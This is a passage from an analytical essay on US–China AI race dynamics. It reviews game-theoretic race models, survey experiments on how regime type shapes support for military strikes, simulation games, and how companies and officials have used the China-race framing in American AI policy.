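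### What happens when enmity is overstated

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e) through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects, but their model does not explain where enmity comes from. Critics of the democracy-against-autocracy framing therefore have to add the claim that it makes people believe e is higher than it really is.

Suppose that μ = 1 and that a rival's safe victory would be half as good as one's own, so the true e is 0.5. Both teams take full precautions, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. Then speeches and essays persuade both teams that e is 0.8. Each lowers its safety to 0.625, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 37.5%. Using the true e, each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.75 to 0.47, although neither the technology nor the balance of power has changed.

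The framing is mostly American, so it may be more realistic to assume that only one team overstates e. If the other team still thinks e is 0.5 but knows what its rival believes, the same reasoning gives safety levels of about 0.78 for the first team and 0.86 for the second, with a disaster risk of about 18%. The second team is no more hostile than before, but it cuts its precautions because its rival has become less careful, which makes losing to that rival worse. In this model, American alarm could reduce Chinese safety margins even if no one in Beijing became more hostile in response.

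A defender of the framing can answer that 0.8 was the correct value of e all along. If a rival's victory would mean a permanent dictatorship enforced by machines, a government that acts as if e were 0.5 is mistaken, and correcting it is helpful. The true value of e is a judgement about politics, so the model cannot determine it. But even if e is 0.8, the outcome is bad, because each team's expected payoff is 0.375 when both cut corners, compared with 0.6 when both take full precautions. High enmity explains why neither team will slow down alone, but both still have good reason to want an agreement they could verify.

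Enmity (e) in this model also depends on how bad a disaster would be. It is the gap in value between one's own victory and the rival's, divided by the gap between one's own victory and a disaster. If someone who thought a disaster would be a damaging accident decides that it would kill everyone, their e falls, even though they dislike the rival as much as before. Two people can therefore agree about the Chinese Communist Party and still disagree about whether to race.

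*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of this comparison. An American government is about to build superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one instead if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so e is 1 and it goes ahead. If it considered Chinese dominance less than half as bad as losing control, and expected China to keep control of its own system, holding back would be better.

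Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses an enmity above 1, because it treats disaster as better than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention such cases but don't analyze them. Extending their formula to an enmity of e = 2 gives two teams a 75% risk of disaster at μ = 1. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who revived the slogan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe several powers taking this gamble at once as "global Russian roulette," in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

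Officials do not need to be nearly that hostile to take the gamble. An official choosing between a rival's certain, safe victory and their own victory with disaster risk p does better to gamble whenever p is smaller than e. With an enmity of 0.2, they would do better to accept even a 19% risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

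### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A number they call decisiveness, m, determines how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. If the states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, and to 88% when m is 20.

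States rarely cut corners on safety when they gain little by it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that higher enmity lowers safety in each version of their model. They also qualify the finding that information is dangerous. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, public knowledge improves safety because states often discover that their capabilities are too far apart for corner-cutting to matter.

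The framing could therefore do harm in two ways. The claim that the race is between democracy and autocracy raises e. The claim that a lead of a few months could settle everything in effect raises m as well, and people can make it without mentioning democracy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was within reach. Secrecy and spending rose, and the Americans went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war between 1940 and 1942, which would have encouraged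 secrecy and haste anyway.

Another of their changes makes hostility more damaging. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality the losing side also tests and deploys systems during the race. If both sides' precautions count equally towards the outcome, the disaster risk rises from 37.5% to 62.5% (with μ = 1, an enmity of 0.8 and no luck). Each state takes fewer precautions because some of the benefit now goes to a rival whose victory it dreads.

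Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers it by 1.

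Making the technology safer can increase the total risk in this model, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has slightly more than a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, the state that is behind does not dare to deploy anything. If research lowers that chance to just below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total risk goes up.

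Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Two very hostile states reach that point sooner because they were already deploying the most dangerous versions of their AI and cannot become much more reckless. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a race between very hostile states than in one between mildly hostile states. But Stafford and colleagues find that hostility itself raises the risk whenever it has any effect.

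Other models produce unsafe racing without any hostility. In evolutionary models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers adopt whichever strategy pays best. Safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, so competition can favour unsafe ones even if nobody cares who else wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) combines a model of this kind with an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. In the model, competition can favour unsafe behaviour that depends on what the opponent does. The researchers conclude that unsafe choices came more from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind than from a taste for risk. The experiment varied only the size of the risk and kept the competition the same, so the results support the general worry about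 races but don't test the effect of hostile language.

### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

Katzke and Futerman think any argument for racing needs two premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises should expect a race to end badly, even for the country in front.

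The rival might attack before the leader finished. If American superintelligence would make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong motive to strike data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. China might not attack if it had not noticed what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but nobody could hide so large a project for long. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then it would have to be close behind, which would leave the Americans no time to spend on safety.

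If the leader did finish, it might lose control of what it had built. A decisive strategic advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and control methods are most likely to fail during such a leap. If the leader kept control, a handful of people would command a force that no court or legislature could check, which Katzke and Futerman see as a threat to the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

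They conclude that two well-informed governments would be in what they call a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even quite imperfect verification could work. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that better algorithms, or methods of spreading training over many sites, could change that.

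The argument works best against people who hold both premises in their strictest form. Katzke and Futerman say there is no reason to race against a rival that does not yet take AI seriously. But Aschenbrenner expected China to take it seriously later, in which case the United States might want a head start. A government could also take AI seriously enough to race but not seriously enough to risk a nuclear war. And the 11% figure depends on the assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race, which people who accept the framing would deny.

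The competing model is the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in the title of a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this model captures the view of people who want to race. Their paper, *Against racing to AGI*, starts with it and revises its payoffs one at a time.

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
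|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. Counting the dangers of a race makes a mutual race worse for everybody but does not change what either country should do, because racing still scores higher than holding back, whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Warning governments about the dangers is therefore not enough in this model. Racing stops being the obvious choice only when a country doubts that winning would let it dominate, and holding back becomes attractive only when cooperation offers an added benefit. With the numbers in the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three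 chance that its rival will too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. An advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one a single step behind. Rivals can also copy leading models by training on their outputs, or steal them. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers.

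The last row is the weak point of their revision, because the step from 3 to 5 assumes that the two governments could obtain the benefits of cooperation, which advocates of racing doubt. The payoff for holding back alone also stays at 0 throughout, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum never dispute the claim that a rival's victory would be terrible. They decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless. They argue that no country is ever in that position, because its own choice affects what the opponent does.

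### Whether a lead can buy safety

Aschenbrenner argued for getting far ahead because a close race is dangerous. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A country two years ahead could spend a year on alignment and still finish first.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. Suppose both teams know that one leads by an amount Δ. To overtake, the laggard would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to try. A bigger lead therefore allows more safety, but less so as enmity rises. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level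 is 0.8 if enmity is 0.5 and only 0.4 if enmity is 1. If the effort to double a lead also doubles the enmity, through export controls or talk of dominance, the leader is no more careful than before.

Stafford and colleagues add a reason to worry about moderate leads. When enmity is low, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits and the race is fairly safe. A hostile laggard that is not far behind takes the most risks, because it can still win, but only by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risks too. In that situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the United States was several months ahead, which sounds more like this situation than the commanding lead Aschenbrenner had in mind.

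His plan also depends on several conditions outside the models. The leader must know roughly how far ahead it is and prevent rivals from stealing its work. The rival must not sabotage or attack the project. The companies in the leading country must slow down together, or they will use up the lead competing with each other. Someone must recognise when to stop and have the authority to order it, and the extra months must be enough to solve the problem.

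Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on whether a country that has been racing could stop. They borrow a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range people know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and tests show when a system is about to leave it. The tests are useful only if the developer can respond by holding back. A race makes holding back harder, which reduces the value of much current safety research, since it consists of tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals.

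They also argue that racing reduces the time available to prepare before any lead can add to it. If a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Suppose AGI would take six years at a moderate pace but three in a race, and the winner spends its entire six-month lead on safety. The world then has three and a half years to prepare instead of six.

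A lead would also have to provide time to solve problems other than alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several, including the misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. Solving these takes laws, public debate and agreements with other countries, which faster computers can do little to speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge a serious counterargument. Progress in alignment may depend on studying advanced systems and using them as researchers. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety research, and the extra years would be worth less than they seem. A short period with very capable AI could then be more useful than a long one with weaker systems. Aschenbrenner hoped to use the lead this way, for extra alignment work during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself. They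 reply that such an explosion would also make it easier to lose control, so the leader might have its largest lead when it was least able to use it.

Defenders of racing can also reject the six-year comparison. If China would reach AGI in four years whatever the United States did, the six-year path was never available, and the more careful option would be for the United States to get there in three years, a year before China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that not racing makes the opponent substantially less likely to start a race, and that racing might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They are more confident that American racing changes what China believes about its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

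A country could also use its lead to negotiate an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer when each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China would probably not meet that condition, because he wanted to offer it only once the United States was clearly going to win and would have little need to keep its side.

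## Survey experiments and simulation games

Survey experiments can test whether wording makes real people feel anything like the enmity in the race models. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same description of a situation except for one detail, such as whether a rival country is a democracy. If the groups answer differently, that detail is probably the reason.

### Regime type and support for an attack

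The best-known of these experiments concerns nuclear weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support a military strike on a country that was close to building a nuclear bomb. Some participants read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support for a strike was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 points lower in the United States, when the country was a democracy. The democracy label reduced support mainly by making the country seem less threatening and an attack seem more immoral. It had much less effect on how costly or successful people expected a strike to be.

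Johns and Davies, in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, also found the British and American publics somewhat more willing to use force against dictatorships than against democracies. The moral part of the effect does not depend on fear, so someone might think a Chinese AI laboratory is no more dangerous than a French one and still have fewer moral objections to sabotaging it.

*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Bell and Quek, 2018) reports a similar experiment in China. Participants read about an unnamed country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months, had unclear motives and had refused every request to stop. This is fairly close to how people describe a rival on the verge of superintelligence. Among the Chinese respondents, 32.9% favoured joining a strike if the country was a democracy and 38.8% if it was not. This gap of about six points is half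 the size of the British and American ones. Whether the country was China's ally had about as large an effect, while the effect of trade was close to zero.

This result counts against theories in which people fear political systems unlike their own, since those theories predict that Chinese people would find a foreign democracy more threatening. Chinese respondents might understand "democracy" differently from Westerners, so Bell and Quek looked at respondents with more contact with the outside world, who are more likely to use the word as Westerners do. The effect was similar or smaller among them, so an unusual definition probably does not explain the result. The Chinese public therefore seems unlikely to fear the United States merely for being a democracy. Critics of the framing can reply that China is alarmed instead by a democracy announcing that it must win, and Bell and Quek's participants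 read no such announcement.

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) found that both ordinary citizens and a group of elite decision-makers thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. An official who believes that autocracies never back down has less reason to expect restraint from one, and so less reason to show restraint in return.

In 2025 three political scientists, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, argued that these experiments had really measured racial prejudice. They said that people who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country and are therefore reluctant to attack it. If they were right, calling China an autocracy would add little to whatever prejudice Americans already had. In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025), Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the critics' data, mostly using tests the critics had registered in advance. The effect of democracy was almost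 the same whether or not participants knew the country's racial make-up. In a second, larger survey the effect was weaker for countries described as non-white, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, but on this evidence regime type matters independently of race.

The finding applies less clearly to the framing of AI. The experiments measure what happens when people learn that an unfamiliar country is not a democracy. Americans already know this about China, so a speech about it can only remind them or persuade them that it matters more than they thought. Kertzer and four colleagues reran several well-known survey experiments with different amounts of detail and reported in 2023 that added context generally shrank the effects. A single message stressing China's political system would therefore probably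 shift Americans' views by less than 11 points.

### How the two publics read each other

The critics' argument also requires each side to overlook how the other sees its moves. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this with parallel experiments in China and the United States. Both publics showed the misperceptions that drive a security dilemma, and the Chinese public showed them more strongly.

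Diplomats often recommend empathy as the cure, so the three researchers asked participants to take the other country's point of view. This changed participants' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. It could backfire when people felt the other side threatened their country's identity or goals. People who believe a rival wants to dominate them presumably imagine that desire when asked to take the rival's point of view. Abbe (2026), reviewing behavioural research for American policymakers, also warns that perspective-taking between the two countries is risky.

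*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, by contrast, reports that considering an issue from other states' perspectives raises public support for international agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. The results may differ because people weighing a treaty can discover that the other side has reasonable concerns, whereas people weighing a rival's military move may discover only new reasons to worry. Casting AI as a struggle that one political system must win makes judging it less like weighing a treaty and more like weighing a rival's military move.

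Reminding people of reasons for calm doesn't seem to help much either. In a 2025 study, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page on Quek, he and Bell surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted participants to think about factors that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma, including trade between the two countries, nuclear deterrence, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. A prompt is a weak substitute for a real change in circumstances, but the result suggests that replacing harsh language with soothing language would achieve little by itself.

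American words can nonetheless affect Chinese opinion. During the US-China trade war, Quek and Koo found some effective ways for the Chinese government to present a retreat to its own public as a win. But the United States could undo the effect by describing the outcome as an American win, even if it was the one backing down. An earlier experiment, which Quek and Johnston ran in China in 2015, also suggests this. Respondents thought better of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute if he cited the costs to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation, but worse of one who gave in to American military threats.

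Both experiments concern compromise more than racing, so they are relevant to the critics' claim that the framing undermines agreements. A Chinese government that wanted to accept limits on AI would find them harder to defend at home if Washington had presented them as the terms of a democratic victory. Aschenbrenner's bargain would have this problem because it would be offered from a winning position.

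Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, gives experimental evidence from the United States and China that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. This complicates the structural realists' reply that the rivalry comes from power alone. If leaders react similarly, power drives rivalry partly through psychology that language could influence. A long American lead in AI might also not make Americans feel safe enough to use it to proceed more cautiously.

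### Messages about an AI race

The experiment closest to the dispute over AI is now old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in an American survey published in 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. GovAI is a research institute that studies how to govern AI. Zhang and Dafoe told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

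- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and appealing to the good of humanity.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

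Only Musk's warning made a clear difference. According to GovAI, it reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect on either answer, but this is weak evidence that such talk is harmless. Everyone in the survey, including the people who read no article, had just learned that a race was beginning, so there was no comparison group that had heard nothing about one. The nationalist article may have added little to what its readers already knew. No version described the contest as one between democracy and autocracy.

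Musk's and Hawking's messages both warned of a catastrophic war, but only one worked. Small changes in wording or speaker evidently matter, which is a reason not to conclude much from a single message. Zhang and Dafoe also ran the experiment before the American export controls and before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public.

Warnings about AI in general may have a different effect from warnings about a race. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses. People with hawkish views were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as necessary in a dangerous world. The survey did not vary the messages respondents saw,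 so worry about AI may not have caused the support. Still, publicising AI's dangers may not make people want to slow down. For example, an American who hears that superintelligence could be catastrophic may conclude that the United States should build it first.

### What people want from AI rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 about what kind of AI regulation they prefer. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. In the combined sample, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. They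 also favoured government over company control and international over national rules, but by only about a quarter as much.

Unlike the sample overall, Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and they leaned towards safety so slightly that the result could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Americans clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The overall preference for international rules therefore came from the other five countries, although any agreement to slow an AI race would depend most on China and the United States.

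Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences follow a country's competitive position. That explanation supports the view that power shapes attitudes. But years of hearing about a race could have produced the same pattern, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. The proposals also never mentioned a rival. People who choose safety over innovation in the abstract might choose differently if safety meant letting China get ahead, the trade-off that the framing stresses.

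Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and about 120 AI researchers who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties and organisations over companies or national governments. Voters also wanted slower development than the researchers did. That looks like stronger American support for international rules than Lundgren and Tallberg found, but the two studies gave respondents different options. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had emailed 8,000 researchers, so the 120 or so who took part were a small, self-selected group.

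### Simulation games

Unlike questionnaires, games can show what people do when a rival responds to them. In "Intelligence Rising", players act as governments and technology companies through several rounds of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 of these games, run over four years. It describes races as destabilising and cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements that they then had trouble maintaining.

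These games are weak evidence about real governments. Their lessons come from the organizers' experience and don't provide a reliable count of how often players raced or cooperated. The designers decided how dangerous it would be to skip precautions and how much players would gain from speed. The game also serves as training for present and future decision-makers, who may learn during play that cooperation is the intended answer. An American playing China relies on an American idea of how China would act. The games also did not compare different descriptions of the same rival, so they cannot isolate the effect of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing.

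Laboratory games give researchers more control but are less realistic. In experiments published in 2016, Quek gave players a nuclear option that favoured whoever struck first. Pairs of players mostly stayed peaceful, but players used the option much more often when more than two of them had it. This fits the race models in which adding competitors increases the danger.

### From the public to the people in charge

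Most of these participants will never decide when to release an AI model, but that may matter less than it seems. In a 2022 review of 162 paired comparisons between political elites and the public, Kertzer found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. He and three colleagues also found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. In a later experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups initially judged an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. If committees in Washington work like this and decide early that China is racing, they could keep believing it despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

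Public opinion can also influence officials directly. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear enemy when the public supported it. A framing aimed at voters might therefore influence officials who never believed it.

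Officials also influence one another. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. They found a wide range of views, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter reported instances of professional pressure. In that setting, the framing could narrow what officials are willing to propose without changing their private opinions, and a survey of those opinions would not detect this effect.

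Leaders still differ from everyone in these samples, because they have intelligence reports, advisers and long experience of their counterparts. No member of the Chinese leadership has taken part in any of these experiments. People who approve of a strike in a survey also face no consequences if it goes wrong. Reading one article for a few minutes might have less effect than hearing years of speeches, or it might have more, because in real life people also hear replies and get used to the message.

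### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments varies a rival's political system, or whether the rivalry is described as democracy against autocracy, and then measures how much danger from AI people will accept. The critics' claim about safety margins therefore has no direct experimental test, though one would be fairly easy to design.

Participants could play the head of an AI company whose newest model is nearly ready. Early tests have found a fault that might lead to a disaster. Each extra month of testing lowers that risk but gives a foreign rival a better chance of finishing first. Participants choose how many months to wait. Researchers would randomly vary whether the rival is a democracy or an autocracy, and whether the briefing describes ordinary competition or a contest that democracies must win. They would vary the size of the lead separately, to compare its effect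 with that of the briefing's framing. Every version would also have to give the same facts about the rival's strength, intentions and safety practices, or participants would guess them from its political system.

Researchers could then ask each participant the highest risk of disaster they would accept to prevent the rival from building a safe system first, as a rough measure of enmity. The best participants would be engineers, executives and officials, with the public as a comparison. A Chinese version could show people an American announcement of the same AI programme in either commercial or ideological language, and ask whether China should speed up or accept inspections.

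If participants shortened their testing when only the briefing changed, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim about safety margins. If participants responded to the size of the lead but not to the language, the evidence would favour the defenders. An effect in the American version but not the Chinese one would suggest that the framing is dangerous mainly because of how Americans respond to it.

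## How the framing has been used in American AI policy

Without such an experiment, the best evidence of how Americans respond to the framing is how they have used it. Companies and officials have talked about a race with China since 2017, while the US government has written, repealed and rewritten its rules on AI safety. If the framing reduces safety margins, at least some of those decisions should be hard to explain without it.

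### Who invoked the race, and what they wanted

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, follows the race narrative from 2017 to 2025. Transformer's article, which draws on that paper, compares what people said about China with what they wanted from the government, using advertisements, industry papers, official reports and testimony to Congress. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

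In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

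In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and industry insiders held many of its seats. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in military spending on AI, more public money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

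California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first bill in the United States that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. As part of the campaign against it, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The talk of China may have helped to defeat the bill, as may ordinary lobbying by an industry that California relies on for jobs and taxes.

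OpenAI used the framing in its 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted AI "built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", meaning AI made under the Chinese Communist Party. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to justify every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI would benefit from all of these even without foreign competitors.

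These examples show that talk of a race is useful to people with very different goals, but not how much it achieved. Transformer does not compare these campaigns with similar ones that never mentioned China, and companies with this much money might have won as much by talking about jobs. Some of the requests also contradict each other. Anthropic cites the contest with China in asking for tighter export controls, while Nvidia cites it in asking for looser ones, because it thinks America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

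A Judiciary subcommittee held the first Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and heard mostly from industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the themes in 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses. Leach argues that the witnesses' accounts of technology and progress made some kinds of regulation look natural and others unworkable or even "anti-American". The framing could plausibly do harm this way, since a senator who thinks a safety rule is unpatriotic may never ask whether it would work. But two of the six hearings were about election deepfakes and the future of journalism, which have little to do with a race to AGI, and an analysis of themes can't show whether the testimony changed anyone's vote.

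Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines the step from racing to deregulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He is willing to assume that there is a race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country to win it. He thinks three things would have to be true:

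- **A lead would have to last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules would have to slow companies down.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry.
- **Getting ahead without safeguards would have to make the country safer.** He replies that it would help people who spread disinformation or break into computers now, people who want biological weapons later, and in the end would produce AGI that nobody could control.

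His answer about speed is the weakest. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a company that must wait 90 days before releasing a model loses 90 days however clearly the government writes the rule. His answer about lasting leads is stronger. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gave up safety testing to get ahead soon loses its lead and still has the untested systems. This argument would not persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks that even a lead of months could be decisive.

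### Why an interested speaker can still be right

Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in being believed. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. Sacks has also accused the other side of self-interest. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he said in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that suited it. The largest funder of Transformer, one of the main critics, is a foundation that also paid for think tanks behind the Biden administration's export controls.

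A speaker's financial interest doesn't make a claim about China false. Aschenbrenner's investment has no bearing on whether Beijing is racing. It may also have followed from his beliefs, since anyone convinced that AI will transform the economy has good reason to buy shares in the companies that supply it. Zuckerberg had an obvious motive in 2018 for telling senators that Chinese companies were serious competitors, but within a few years TikTok, built by the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of Facebook's biggest rivals.

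A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. If they would have said it whether or not it was true, it should change nobody's mind. Altman had a reason to talk about a Chinese Manhattan Project whether or not one existed, so the officials needed evidence from China. Repetition should also count for less, since a hundred advertisements that three companies paid for are closer to three opinions than to a hundred.

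### Export controls and safety tests under Biden

The framing's effect on policy is easiest to see in the export controls of October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, American concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China as an "authoritarian" state that might reach AGI first. Several of the people who prepared the controls had worked together at a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of them was Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic. A government rarely stops its own companies from selling billions of dollars in goods unless it fears what the buyer will do with them. That fear could have come from China's power as easily as from its political system, but the officials talked about who would reach AGI first and what that would mean.

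Supporters see the controls as a safety measure. If the controls work, fewer developers can build the most powerful systems, and the leading developers have more time to be careful. The framing also gives companies a reason to guard their models against theft. That protects the public too, because criminals who stole a model could remove its safeguards.

The Biden administration was also the first to impose federal requirements on AI safety. Its October 2023 order made companies share safety test results with the government, as CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, noted when the Trump administration later took up the subject. So officials who judged every decision by its effect on the contest with China still wanted to know more about what American models could do. They might have demanded more without a rival, but the framing did not stop them from regulating.

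### The repeal and the Action Plan

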